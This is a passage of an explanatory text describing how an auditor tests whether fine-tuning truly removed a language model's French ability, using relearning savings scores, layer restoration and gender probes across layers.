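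The auditor then continues the relearning runs and plots a second score, accuracy at predicting the next word of unseen French text. The fine-tuned model reaches 90% of the base model's accuracy after about 700 steps and the control after 12,000, which gives a savings score of 0.94. The original threshold only required writing something that counts as French. That is easy to learn, and the fine-tuned model had to undo its suppression first, so the original score mostly reflected suppression. Having only one control matters less with a gap this large.

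Restoring the base model's last four layers in a fine-tuned model makes 85% of its continuations French again. The fine-tuned model's first 20 layers must therefore still supply most of what is needed to produce French.

For gender, by contrast, the retrained probe does little better on the fine-tuned models than on the control, although CKA barely changed. Following the second row of the table, the auditor tries other layers and finds an AUC of 0.89 at layer 6, compared with 0.90 in the base model and 0.71 in the control. The fine-tuned models still encode gender at layer 6, but it is no longer readable at layer 12, either at the noun or at the words after it.

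The model with the restored layers makes gender errors in 21% of its French sentences, compared with 2% for the base model, while its verb errors rise only from 2% to 3%. A general mismatch between the old and new layers would probably have increased both kinds of error. The auditor reports that fine-tuning suppressed French mainly in the last four layers, left topic information largely intact, and damaged the handling of gender somewhere between layers 6 and 12.
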